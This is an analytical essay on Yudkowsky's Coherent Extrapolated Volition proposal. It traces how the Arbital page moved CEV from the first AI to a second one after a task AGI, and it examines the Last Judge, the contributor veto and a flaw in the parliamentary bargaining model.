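The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied terms for the position Yudkowsky was moving towards. In *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, he sorts advanced AIs into four types. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, long-term objectives without waiting for commands. A tool, as in Karnofsky's example, is software not designed to pursue goals of its own. At the October meeting, MIRI's Muehlhauser said he was starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft of the book. When Yudkowsky used the word "sovereign" that day, Amodei had to ask him to repeat it.

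In 2004 Yudkowsky asked what goal to give a sovereign. Bostrom's terms make it easier to separate that question from the question of what kind of AI to build first. Someone can believe that CEV is the right goal for a sovereign and still advise against starting with a sovereign.

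## The Arbital page makes it a goal for the second AI

Yudkowsky gave that advice on Arbital, a reference site for which he wrote many entries on AI alignment. He returned to CEV at length in one entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, where he recommends that a project start with a task AGI, an AI that carries out limited jobs its operators choose, and consider CEV for the AI after that.

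The page has no creation date, but all of it except one passage, including the advice about first and second AIs, very probably dates from 2015 to 2017. According to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, Yudkowsky and other researchers, including Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, wrote much of Arbital's alignment material between about 2015 and 2017. The project ended in 2017, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, and the LessWrong team later worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong. The copy there credits Yudkowsky and unnamed co-editors, and gives 19 August 2023 as the date of the last edit. The one passage that clearly comes from 2023 is marked with the year and Yudkowsky's initials, though someone could have edited the rest later without saying so.

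That puts the page two to four years after the October 2013 meeting, where Yudkowsky described a weaker, supervised AI as a stage researchers might plausibly go through. By the time he wrote for Arbital, he was recommending something like it.

### What he recommends, and how firmly

Yudkowsky calls CEV the "literally optimal or ideal or normative thing to do" with an autonomous superintelligence, provided that its builders are extremely confident they can align it perfectly on a very complicated target. The one-line summary in *By Likes*, an index of Arbital, includes this condition, describing CEV as a direction for an "extremely well-aligned autonomous superintelligence".

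Yudkowsky gives separate advice to builders who can't yet meet that condition. He calls CEV "rather complicated and meta", so it isn't for the first AI anyone tries to build. That AI "should probably be a Task AGI", and everyone in a project might then agree on CEV as an acceptable shared target for their second. He leaves open other kinds of first AI and other targets for the second.

### Three reasons against a first attempt

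A CEV agent would pursue an open-ended mission autonomously. Yudkowsky says only that this brings in all the usual reasons to expect an autonomous AI to be harder to make safe than a task AGI. Those reasons are roughly that a task has an end, so the operators can limit what the AI does to complete it and check the result before they give the next order. CEV has no such end. A small error in the goal could be very damaging, because it would go on having effects and nobody would have a scheduled chance to catch it. Yudkowsky had wanted this independence in 2004 to make CEV fair, because programmers who keep no special role after launch can't steer the outcome in their own favour.

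He also calls CEV "a weird goal" because it involves recursion, with parts of the definition referring to what the procedure produces. He doesn't elaborate on Arbital, but an answer he gave in 2004 illustrates the problem. A reader, Samantha Atkins, suggested that the best goal might be the one most people would have once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that the AI can't find out what "wise" means by asking a wiser version of you, because it would first have to know which changes make you wiser. To show that the question is empty, he replaced "wise" with a nonsense word, saying that you can't ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier.

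Yudkowsky avoided the circle by going in steps. The AI works out what you would mean by wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. It then models a version of you that is wiser in that sense, gets a better definition from that version, and repeats this until the answers stop changing, while tracking how far it has moved from the real you. But each round takes its standard from the one before, so an early mistake would also distort the judgement meant to detect it. Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that different starting definitions might lead to different, self-consistent end points, and didn't much mind as long as they were all good places to live. That is reasonable only if the starting definitions are all decent.

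Replacing CEV with a simpler prediction wouldn't remove the problem. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers an AI that does whatever civilisation would approve of in a thousand years. He points out that the AI's own actions would influence what people came to approve of. If the AI instead predicted a future in which it did nothing, people in that future might have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains.

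His remaining reason is that even simple-sounding terms in the definition, such as "know more" or "extrapolate a human", seem complicated and value-laden. In 2004 he had hoped to frame the question so that its answer would be a matter of fact. The Arbital page has two good examples of why that is hard. One is that extrapolating a person includes giving them at least somewhat more self-control, which Yudkowsky notes raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control which other parts, and a brain scan won't answer that.

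The other example is a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. You could explain to him that his preferences are circular and ask what he would like you to do about it. This is about the simplest possible case of "knowing more", yet Yudkowsky allows that the answer might vary wildly with how you explain it. To choose an explanation, an AI would already need some idea of how informing a person differs from steering him, and people make that distinction according to their values.

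### CEV running on two other systems

These value-laden terms lead Yudkowsky to a design with three layers. The top layer is CEV, which is the goal. If nobody can formally define "know more", the AI has to understand the phrase as its makers intend it. Yudkowsky therefore thinks they might have to build a "Do What I Know I Mean" (DWIKIM) agent, which would follow instructions as they meant them, and then tell it to do CEV. When told to work out what people would want if they knew more, the agent would interpret "knew more" as a sensible person would.

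But what people mean by their instructions is also too complicated to write out formally, so the programmers would have to teach it. That requires a third system, at the bottom, that can learn goals from teaching. The programmers would build this system first, then teach it to do what they know they mean, and finally instruct the resulting agent to carry out CEV.

Yudkowsky adds that this arrangement holds at least until the CEV agent first rewrites itself. The new code needn't keep the two lower layers. The programmers would have until that first rewrite to correct anything they had taught badly. After that, the AI's own understanding of "know more", right or wrong, would already have helped shape the new code.

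The bottom layer has a precedent in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to teach extrapolation to an AI. The middle layer is new. The 2004 essay leaves out the technical side and doesn't suggest that the AI should first become good at following its makers' instructions.

The middle layer also strengthens the case for starting with a task, although Yudkowsky doesn't draw this conclusion himself. Developers who had finished the two lower layers would already have a machine that does what they mean by an instruction. If they went straight to CEV, they would be adding the strangest and least testable part of the design before using what they had already built. A task AGI may not even need the whole middle layer, since an AI with one narrow job has far fewer instructions to understand.

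Yudkowsky thinks it improbable that anyone would do all this correctly "the very first time we build a smarter-than-human intelligence". If the extrapolation found no coherent wishes anywhere, even a wish not to be destroyed by a paperclip-making AI, he would conclude that the builders had defined people's volition in a silly way and should think again. But he wouldn't want a project to take a dozen tries, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. In 2004 he similarly thought that programmers who disliked the outcome should get about three tries and that anyone who needed more was incompetent. He had never expected to get CEV right by trial and error, so the low odds of succeeding the first time were decisive.

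### When CEV could still come first

Yudkowsky thinks CEV could be a good first target only if the concept turns out to be formally simpler than it seems and AGI is unusually far off, which would leave time for a great deal of safety work beforehand.

Yudkowsky needs both a simpler concept and extra time. If programmers could write CEV down in a precise and fairly short form, they would have less to teach the AI and less to worry about in how it interprets CEV. They would still need time to make an autonomous AI safe. Extra time without a simpler concept would let them study each layer for longer, but they would still have to get every layer right on the first attempt.

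Yudkowsky writes that if AGI is 20 years away or less, it seems wiser to think in terms of a task AGI that performs some relatively simple pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with their own AI. He probably wrote this between 2015 and 2017, so the 20 years would end between 2035 and 2037. He doesn't say how much more than 20 years would be enough, and a project with 30 years would still have to find the simpler version of CEV.

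Yudkowsky felt time pressure in 2004 too, but then he took it as a reason to finish a Friendly AI first, while on Arbital he takes it as a reason to give the first AI an easier job. Time pressure alone therefore can't explain why he changed the plan. In between, his estimate of how hard CEV would be to get right had changed, and he now had a smaller job in mind that might be enough to keep people alive.

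### Who gives the first aid

In 2004 Yudkowsky gave that smaller job to CEV. Samantha Atkins asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself, since an AI would be a solution from outside. Yudkowsky answered that the best solution he could imagine was for people to live under CEV for a while, "to give humanity a breathing space to grow up". Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that humanity needs "emergency first aid". He guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would include no more than that, and would leave them to do their own work and decide their own future. He didn't want the AI to argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might stop inventing their own philosophies and ask the machine instead.

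The modest job also made CEV look more feasible. People often asked him what would happen if an AI couldn't predict a person without simulating them in such detail that the simulation was itself a person. He replied that a less accurate model might be good enough for first aid, because people's wishes would probably agree most where the need was most obvious. He even wondered whether crude guesses about living people, based on very little information, would get some of it right.

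On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the task AGI the job of handling the emergency. CEV is instead meant to be what everyone can agree in advance to try next, once that job is done and they have "gotten out from under the shadow of immediate doom".

This changes who decides what the emergency requires. Under the 2004 proposal, the AI would have worked that out from the wishes of everyone alive, whereas a task AGI's operators choose the act and order it. That arrangement is hard to reconcile with a rule Yudkowsky gave programmers in the essay, to "never commit any act without giving some humane higher intelligence a veto". A project that follows the Arbital advice can't get that veto from CEV, because it has postponed CEV. He doesn't discuss this conflict on the Arbital page. He could say that a narrow act leaves most of the future open, so a wiser judge would have less to object to, and that trying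 to build the judge first is more likely to kill everyone. That may be right about the risk, but a small group of people would still make one enormous decision.

An agreement made in advance might limit what such a group does afterwards. To show how people who disagree could reach one, Yudkowsky gives the example of two scientists who dispute the mass of the electron. Millikan's figure is a million times larger than Nannikan's, and neither wants an AI programmed with the other's number or with a compromise. But both could accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence using the rules of probability, especially while neither knows what answer it will reach. Similarly, people with different values might agree on CEV before anyone has computed its output. They could then set up commitments or checks to make sure that whoever builds the later AI is still working on CEV.

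One commenter on Arbital doubted that people would settle on it. They argued that others could just as well propose weighting people by their present influence, or including everyone who has ever lived, as giving every living person equal weight. They added that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter thought the natural way to avoid conflict would be to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break away. The person who replied pointed them to some newly added sections but doubted that these would satisfy them. The objection matters more in CEV's new role than in its old one, because a project that launches CEV first doesn't need anyone else's consent, while an advance agreement is useless if the powerful people it is meant to restrain won't join.

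### Withdrawing the plan and postponing the goal

If builders could align a superintelligence perfectly on any target, an open-ended mission would be no harder to make safe than a single task, the recursion would do no damage, and the AI would understand "know more" correctly. All three of Yudkowsky's reasons would be gone, and by his own ranking the builders should run CEV. He postponed CEV as a goal because it would be difficult to build, and none of his reasons suggests that it would be the wrong thing for a superintelligence to do.

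Yudkowsky retracted the plan. By the time of the Arbital page, he recommended against starting with CEV unless two unlikely conditions held, and he had assigned the job of handling the emergency to a different AI.

Yudkowsky writes that CEV is "not intended as something you'd do with the first AI", but doesn't mention that he had once intended it for that. Someone who learned about CEV from Arbital would think that the task AGI had always come first, while a reader who knew only the 2004 essay might read the sentence as a disavowal.

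The phrase "second AI" also makes the delay sound shorter than it may be. A project could safely complete one limited task and still have no idea how to align a superintelligence perfectly on a very complicated target. Yudkowsky requires extreme confidence before anyone tries, but he doesn't say how a project would know that its confidence was justified.

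## What the Arbital page keeps from 2004 and what it alters

On Arbital, Yudkowsky moves CEV from the first AI to the second and describes it differently. He keeps most of the 2004 proposal but expands some parts and drops others without explaining why.

| Element | Yudkowsky in 2004 | Arbital |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | We knew more | We knew everything the AI knew |
| Thought | We thought faster | We thought as fast as the AI and considered all the arguments |
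| Character | We were more the people we wished we were | We knew ourselves perfectly and could control or change ourselves better |
| Other people | We had grown up farther together | Not in the definition |
| Measures of trust | Spread, muddle and distance | None by name |
| Combining wishes | A strong minority can outweigh a weak majority | The same, with a parliament as the model |
| Extrapolation base | Everyone alive | Everyone alive, with reasons for leaving out others |
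| Self-replacement | The main purpose of the starting procedure | A passing reference |
| Builders' motive | Not to be a jerk | Not to be a jerk |
| Check on the output | Perhaps a Last Judge, who answers yes or no | One person who answers yes or no |
| Selfish majority | A risk that builders shouldn't tinker away | A veto for contributors, a fallback and a safe shutdown |
| Moral theory | CEV has no moral authority | One person's extrapolated volition gives the meaning of "right" |

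### Knowledge, arguments and self-knowledge

Yudkowsky still corrects a person's wishes by imagining a better-informed version of the person. In his Arbital example, a friend asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would want it if they knew what you know. He writes "want*" for what people would want after extrapolation.

The biggest change is to the clause about character. In the 2004 version, the AI disregards Fred's plan to murder Steve because Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The closest case on Arbital is a person who wants to outlaw green shoes and thinks he wants this out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and that knowledge alone would change his mind. But someone else might read the same printout and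 feel comfortable with his bitterness. The Arbital page replaces the 2004 question of whether he wishes he were less bitter with the question of what he would do if he understood himself and could change.

The Arbital page omits "had grown up farther together", the clause about how people change one another. On Arbital, other people appear mainly as a source of arguments, as in a long talk that persuades you to give up revenge on the Capulets. Yudkowsky may have just been shortening the definition, which he introduces with the word "roughly", and the shorter LessWrong entry still quotes his original phrase. But the omission removes one of his answers to the problem of selfish people. When he considered in 2004 that few people might wish to be better, he answered that the extrapolation would also include the social forces that make people nicer.

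The Arbital page also drops the terms spread, muddle and distance, but it keeps two of the problems they described. Where extrapolated people want many different pizza toppings, the AI should leave the toppings alone, much as the 2004 version was supposed to leave options open when spread was high. The example of muddle is a man whose pizza preferences go in a circle. Yudkowsky suggests several ways to help him, such as offering all three toppings at once, working out which he would enjoy most, or letting him choose while making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. It would be less helpful to give him green peppers because you like them, or to give a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best to him. In 2004 muddle mainly reduced the weight of a wish, whereas on the Arbital page the AI looks for a way to help despite it.

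The Arbital page has no replacement for distance, which may be the most serious loss. Distance had limited how far the AI could act on the wishes of selves that nobody alive would understand. In a comment on Arbital, a reader raises the philosopher Sobel's objection to ideal advisor theories, which say that what is good for you is what a perfectly informed version of you would advise. Such an advisor might find your present life so inferior that it recommends death. The reader proposes giving the advisor only knowledge and skills that you could acquire with enough time and resources, so that it sees you as misinformed rather than hopeless. This again limits how far to extrapolate. The 2004 rules would also have helped, because under them distance weakened positive instructions much faster than warnings.

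### Living people, and what they can add later

On Arbital, Yudkowsky still says coherence isn't a majority vote, but he now explains it with Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model. That model handles uncertainty between ethical theories by giving each a limited amount of influence, which can be concentrated on the decisions that matter most under that theory. Yudkowsky argues that vegans, similarly, shouldn't need to seize control of a CEV project to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should win. In 2023 he added a note conceding that one version of this bargaining is dangerous. His rules on weighting were optional in 2004, but on Arbital he uses the strength of people's preferences to reassure minorities that they can safely accept CEV.

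The extrapolation base is the same as in 2004, but Yudkowsky defends it at much greater length. He argues against including all mammals because the builders could be wrong about mammals' moral importance, and if they are right, extrapolated humans can decide to protect them. Animals might also have very strange extrapolated wishes. For example, they might outvote humans and choose a world in which today's animals become "God-Emperors" who rule over other, suffering animals.

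Yudkowsky notices that the people building the AI could use these same arguments to leave out everyone else. Including other people could also be wrong, and their wishes could also contain something horrible. He therefore relies on a political argument. Animals don't sponsor the project, permit it or get angry at people who try to take over the world. The same argument excludes the dead, even though their wishes would be less alien than animals' and some of them contributed to human progress. The physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if he is left out, but living people's extrapolated volitions can add him if they think that would be fair.

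But the base also includes people who can't protest either, such as young children, tribes that have never heard of AI and any cryonics patients who could be revived. Yudkowsky includes them because ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, because they will be present in the future, because their relatives might object, and because the boundary stays simple. Animals alive today are also powerless, and some may be present in that future. It is hard to justify including an isolated tribe on political grounds alone, or stopping at humans on grounds of kindness alone, so Yudkowsky needs both arguments to draw the line where he does.

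Yudkowsky answers people who think he drew the line in the wrong place by saying that humanity can move it later. This is the main part of the initial dynamic that survives on Arbital, although the page doesn't use the term. He mentions in passing that the AI may rewrite itself, and he lets people's volitions enlarge the base, but he no longer presents replacement as the purpose of CEV. Someone who read only the Arbital page could easily mistake CEV for a permanent arrangement, which is close to the confusion he found in his own essay.

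### What "right" means

In 2004 Yudkowsky denied that humanity's extrapolated volition would have any moral authority. If he disagreed with it, he wouldn't be under "the slightest obligation" to change his mind. But he used a personal version of the idea for his own moral judgements. He wrote that the best he could do was to call right the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on.

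He turned this into a theory in 2008, in a series of posts on metaethics, the study of what sort of thing goodness is. In one of them, *The Meaning of Right*, he argues that what is right is "an abstract computation" that doesn't depend on the state of anyone's brain. Wanting to kill someone and thinking it was right wouldn't make it right.

This sounds odd for a theory in which we find out what is right by extrapolating brains. The Alignment Forum's *Normative extrapolated volition* explains it with six apples on a table. Their number is the result of applying a rule, "count the apples", to the table, and someone who miscounts doesn't change how many there are. On this theory, rightness is the result of applying a much more complicated rule to possible states of the world. The rule starts with what a person values now. It then takes account of arguments that might change their mind, and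 of their own standards for telling a valid argument from something that merely changes minds. An AI would need those standards because a rotating pattern of pixels might hack someone's brain and change their mind without giving them a reason.

A person's brain at a given moment determines which rule they mean by "right", and the rule stays fixed after that. If someone gave you a pill that made you want to kill people, it would change what you want without making killing right. Nobody can run the full extrapolation, so everyone remains uncertain about its result. But if a trustworthy AI modelled your mind well and told you that after enough thought you wouldn't want to eat cows, you would have learned something about whether eating cows is right. In 2004, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep such reasoning to itself.

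The Alignment Forum entry relates the theory to several academic ideas, including reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements until they fit together, ideal advisor theories, and Frank Jackson's moral functionalism. It also answers a familiar objection, that if extrapolated volition were the same thing as goodness, it would be pointless to ask whether extrapolated volition is good, but the question plainly isn't pointless. The entry replies that two things can be identical without this being obvious, and that it may take long thought to see it. This shows that the identity is possible, and the case for accepting it is that it leaves most of ordinary moral thinking in place.

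The Arbital page's account doesn't preserve the feeling that a valid moral argument should persuade any mind. Under that account, an AI that wants only paperclips isn't trying to do what is right, and it isn't mistaken about what is right.

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell that matters more for CEV. When Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, they disagree. But if "wrong" refers to Bob's norms when Bob says it, Sally can accept that Bob's norms forbid abortion and still hold her own view. Chappell concludes that Yudkowsky is analysing something other than morality. Yudkowsky replies that moral disagreement, error and progress were the main reasons he developed the theory.

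The theory can explain how Bob might be wrong about his own values. It can also explain his disagreement with Sally if both are trying to answer the same question. But on Arbital, Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that every human has the same implicit moral questions. If Bob's and Sally's questions really differ, extrapolation could leave each of them right by their own standard, and Chappell's objection would apply to their disagreement.

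The moral theory therefore gives Bob a reason to care about his own extrapolated volition, but not necessarily a reason to let an AI combine it with Sally's. To justify combining them, Yudkowsky needs an argument about how people with different values should treat one another.

### Agreeing on a procedure first

In 2004, Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the first AI. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world, and asked the reader, as a third party, what general policy a programmer should follow. Yudkowsky would delete the reader's name from any advice before looking at it, so the reader couldn't advise him to give them the world and probably wouldn't want him to give it to Dennis.

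On Arbital, the same idea becomes one of CEV's primary purposes. Yudkowsky calls CEV a meta-level ideal, a method people can accept without agreeing on the answer, like the rules of evidence his two scientists share.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, which is that Alice and Bob may want different futures even after perfect extrapolation, whereas an electron has only one mass, so at least one of the scientists is mistaken. Yudkowsky accepts this and makes a different argument. Suppose Alice asks Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to support running her extrapolated volition instead of Bob's. She can hardly claim that justice requires it, so she has to convince them that her extrapolated wishes are more likely than Bob's to match theirs. Yudkowsky then asks why they shouldn't just extrapolate everyone, which he thinks is the obvious meeting point.

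The commenter who proposed rival weightings on Arbital didn't think any of them was obvious enough. Besides weighting people by their present influence or including everyone who has ever lived, people could argue for including every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate, or the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter also asked what someone should do if they became dictator of the world tomorrow and didn't want to be a jerk. The dictator could divide all resources equally among living people or leave things as they are, but people would have good reason to object to either, so not wanting to be a jerk isn't enough to decide between them.

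One response, from a LessWrong comment on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, is that people's "amoral" preferences are mostly about their own lives, and that the universe has enough resources for different people to live in different ways. The commenter on Arbital had anticipated this and thought it was true of people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens elsewhere in the world, and those preferences compete for the same resources. Some conflict directly. If one person wants to own artificial people as slaves and another wants there to be no slaves anywhere, more resources can't satisfy both.

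The reply to the commenter pointed to new sections on the extrapolation base and on selfish majorities. The section on the base is mostly about whom to include, but the commenter also asked how much each person should count. A rich investor could accept that every living person belongs in the base and still demand more influence than others. The section on selfish majorities would give him a little more, because it gives people who contribute to the project a veto.

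### One bit from the Last Judge

Both versions of CEV also let someone look at the result before the AI acts. In 2004 Yudkowsky called this person the Last Judge, to be chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the extrapolated outcome and return only a 1 or a 0, so they could stop the AI but not adjust its output.

Yudkowsky saw a strong case against having a judge at all. If Americans from 1800 were shown America in 2000, abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but he thought most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led there. He considered it guaranteed that something about a good future would horrify people today, precisely because things would get better, so a judge might prevent moral progress. But he also had a general safety rule against trusting anything until you have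 seen it work better than you do. He expected a finished theory of Friendly AI to settle whether it needed a judge.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky illustrates the same conflict by imagining ancient Greek programmers who attempt CEV. If they look at the result, they may be appalled that nobody dies gloriously in battle and be tempted to override it. If they refuse on principle to look, they may miss a mistake in their attempt that turns the world into paperclips. He adds that looking could itself be dangerous, because something in the simulated future might hack the mind of whoever sees it.

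The solution is still a volunteer who says only "proceed" or "stop". After a "stop", the programmers mustn't learn anything else, since they could use the details to change the procedure until they liked the result. Yudkowsky suggests putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop". This would keep the volunteer from talking, but it would also give them a strong personal reason to approve.

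A human judge could recognise a world full of paperclips, but would find it much harder to tell a moral disaster from moral progress that shocks them.

### When most people might be selfish

In 2004 Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that only 20% of people care about niceness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% wouldn't vote for a world that was terrible for themselves, but they might allow anyone with a computer to create innocent artificial minds and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the 20%, or to make sure the 20% grew up selfish too.

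"As I currently construe CEV, this is a real possibility," Yudkowsky wrote, but he refused to add a rule against it to the starting procedure. He argued that any extra rule might contain a mistake, or forbid something that made more sense than he realised. Extrapolated humanity might also turn out to be kind, which would make his interference unnecessary. And he saw no point in using CEV if programmers tampered with it to get the outcome they wanted.

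A reader, Christian Rovner, wasn't comfortable with this. Yudkowsky suggested that Rovner's morality included inalienable rights, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and that CEV seemed to put those rights to a vote. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them, and that if he wrote ten rights into the AI himself, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights to whatever replaced the first version, but he insisted that "either humanity has the power of determination, or the programmers do". The programmers could refuse to go ahead and could appoint a Last Judge.

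On Arbital, Yudkowsky makes the case harder. Fred pays for the project, Grace works on it, and Evelyn has decided not to oppose it. They find that 90% of humanity would happily own artificial people as slaves, and that no reasonable way of extrapolating them changes this. The majority would also gain so much that the minority would lose in the parliament even if it objected strongly.

Yudkowsky argues that every reason for handing control to the majority now fails. Fairness to the majority conflicts with fairness to the artificial people. Fred and Grace wouldn't be betraying their supporters, since in this scenario the 90% neither supported the project nor even permitted it. They can't be deferring to better moral judgement either, because by their own standards the majority's judgement isn't better. So he proposes a three-stage process:

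1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive. It then extrapolates the project's contributors alone, and they vote yes or no on everyone's CEV. If they vote yes, the AI runs it.
2. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but removes the parts of people's decision-making that would act unilaterally and without concern for others if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback, and if they vote yes, the AI runs it.
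3. If they vote no again, the AI shuts down safely. People then rethink the project or follow a course they agreed on in advance.

The AI has to ignore some of what extrapolated people would think about this process. It extrapolates everyone as if they had no worries about the vote, to avoid the problem Yudkowsky had noticed with the donors' veto in 2010. The contributors have to decide only whether everyone's CEV is too horrible to allow, and mustn't reject it because they expect to like the fallback better.

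A simpler solution would be to leave some people out from the start. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* recommends extrapolating only a certain subset of humanity, although it accepts that including everyone is the obvious point of agreement. It grants that knowledge and intelligence might bring out a psychopath's more humane values, but warns that nobody can count on this. In 2004 Yudkowsky had already rejected the related idea of giving more weight to wise and kind people, because he thought that programmers who chose the criteria would be taking over the world by proxy. On Arbital he proposes at least trying to include everyone first.

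### Whether the veto gives up impartiality

The three-stage process may not respect the impartiality Yudkowsky defended in 2004, when he wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else." On Arbital, contributors get an extra vote, weighted by how much they contributed. He suggests measuring this by what they did, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or how much they did compared with what they could have done. Under any of these measures, people with no part in the project have no say at this stage. It isn't clear that Evelyn has a say either, unless deciding not to oppose the project counts as a contribution.

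A veto by itself is consistent with the essay, in which the builders may refuse to launch the AI but may not steer it. It may even be fairer than leaving the decision to a Last Judge. The contributors' extrapolated selves would know more and would have considered more arguments, so they should be less likely than a living judge to mistake progress for something horrible.

If the contributors vote no, the fallback produces a different future rather than only stopping the AI. Yudkowsky had already allowed for this in 2004. If the first attempt failed, he would let programmers try something else, such as extrapolating an idealised generic human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He allowed them three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since choosing one of three options takes log₂ 3 bits. The process on Arbital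 also has three possible endings, so by the same measure it gives contributors no more influence than he had already allowed. The new fallback also still starts from real, living people, while the 2004 alternatives replaced them with imaginary ones.

Counting bits doesn't show how different the options are, though, or who wrote them. The people who design the fallback decide in advance which kind of selfishness to remove. Yudkowsky thinks the rule is fair because anyone who objects to it undermines their own case. If acting unilaterally is all right, then the builders can unilaterally remove the parts of people that would do so. This argument works against someone who thinks that power justifies itself. It is less convincing against a person who would impose a religion on everyone because he sincerely cares about their souls. He wouldn't ask what they would want on reflection, but his motive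 isn't selfish, so it isn't clear whether the rule would remove that part of him.

The three-stage process handles Yudkowsky's 2004 al-Qaeda thought experiment fairly well. If al-Qaeda programmers used it and their extrapolated selves still hated everyone else's idea of a good future, they could block that future but not replace it with their own. They might have to give up the AI altogether.

Yudkowsky therefore abandons equal treatment when a majority's wishes are terrible enough, but keeps most of the ban on steering. But this protects the future only from outcomes that the contributors would reject. If 90% of humanity would accept slavery for artificial people, the contributors may well be among them, and would then vote yes.

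## The 2023 note concedes a flaw in how volitions are combined

On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model to reassure minorities such as vegans that they can safely accept CEV. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals would be safe to give an AI, objected that the same model gives enormous power to people who want to hurt everyone else. Yudkowsky accepts this objection in a signed note he added below the passage in 2023.

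### A parliament that believes in a lottery

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the model for a different purpose, to help one person decide how to act when they don't know which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain, trade support and vote. Bostrom's example is someone who thinks egoism has a 90% chance of being right and utilitarianism, which counts everyone's happiness, has a 10% chance. This person might donate some of their income to existential risk research and otherwise live selfishly.

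Under ordinary voting the egoists would have no reason to concede anything, so Bostrom has the delegates believe that the parliament will choose at random, with an option that has 10% of the votes having a 10% chance of winning. In fact the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. Newberry and Ord (2021) worked the model out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They kept this false belief because it gives even a large majority a reason to offer small groups a compromise.

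If the delegates can't agree on anything, they each vote for their own favourite, and the imagined lottery amounts to picking one delegate at random and obeying them. This is the random-dictator baseline. Newberry and Ord dislike the name, since they expect delegates to reach a compromise before they vote. But the compromise depends on what would happen without one, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call the disagreement point. A party will accept only a deal that is at least as good for it as the disagreement point, and a party that gains little from a deal is in a stronger bargaining position. In a parliament for CEV, the delegates represent extrapolated people instead of theories, and each has an equal chance of becoming dictator.

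### What 1% of people could demand

Yudkowsky supposes that 1% of people are "trolls" who would like to create Hell for everyone but themselves. He also supposes that a unit of resources can do 100 units of harm but at most 1 unit of good.

Suppose the other 99% agree with one another, and count a future that uses all resources as they wish as 1, a future with nothing in it for them as 0, and Hell as −100. Without a deal, they expect

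0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

The trolls now offer to harm nobody in exchange for control of all the resources. The 99% would get 0, which is slightly better than −0.01, so their delegates should accept.

The trolls' power comes from the ratio of harm to good. If a troll dictator would merely keep everything, the other 99% would concede no more than 1% of the resources to avoid the lottery. The worse the harm, the more they would concede:

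| Harm a unit of resources can do | Value of no deal to the 99% | Most they would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 99 | 0 | 100% |

Above 99, they would also accept some actual harm, which is the case Cederborg described. His fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. The fanatics would trade a small chance of inflicting that punishment for the certainty of a lesser one, and the heretics' delegates would agree in order to avoid the risk of the far worse one. For example, if the worst punishment is −10,000, a 1% chance of it lowers the value of no deal to −99.01. The heretics should then accept a certain punishment of −99, which is about as bad as Yudkowsky's Hell.

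Yudkowsky specifies that the trolls really want this and aren't just saying so to get a better deal, so a rule against giving in to threats wouldn't help. The trolls would also have no chance of winning, because the parliament actually picks whichever option gets the most votes. The 99% would give up the future to avoid an outcome that was never going to happen. But telling the delegates how the vote is decided would bring back the problem that Bostrom's trick was meant to solve. Cederborg points out that any majority that votes together, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

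Yudkowsky writes that the trolls could "steal the entire future". On his figures, the 99% would give up that much at most, but their delegates might hold out for better terms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the Nash bargaining solution, which raises each party's gain over the disagreement point to the power of its share of the parliament, multiplies the results, and picks the outcome with the highest product. If trolls value controlling all the resources as much as being dictator, this rule would give them only about 2% of the resources. They would get everything if Hell were about 9,900 times as bad as Heaven is good. Cederborg's argument still holds, because he puts no limit on the punishments an AI could invent.

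One reader replied to Cederborg that people's preferences do have a limit. Someone wouldn't accept the lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of the greater one, the reader argued, if the lesser was already close to the worst thing they can care about. Cederborg agreed that this would prevent the deal, but thought a clever AI could always find something much worse. He also gave a milder example, in which Steve wants everyone else punished. Steve will drop the demand in return for a bonus, such as extra resources or more say over distant galaxies, and the more hateful he is, the larger the bonus he gets.

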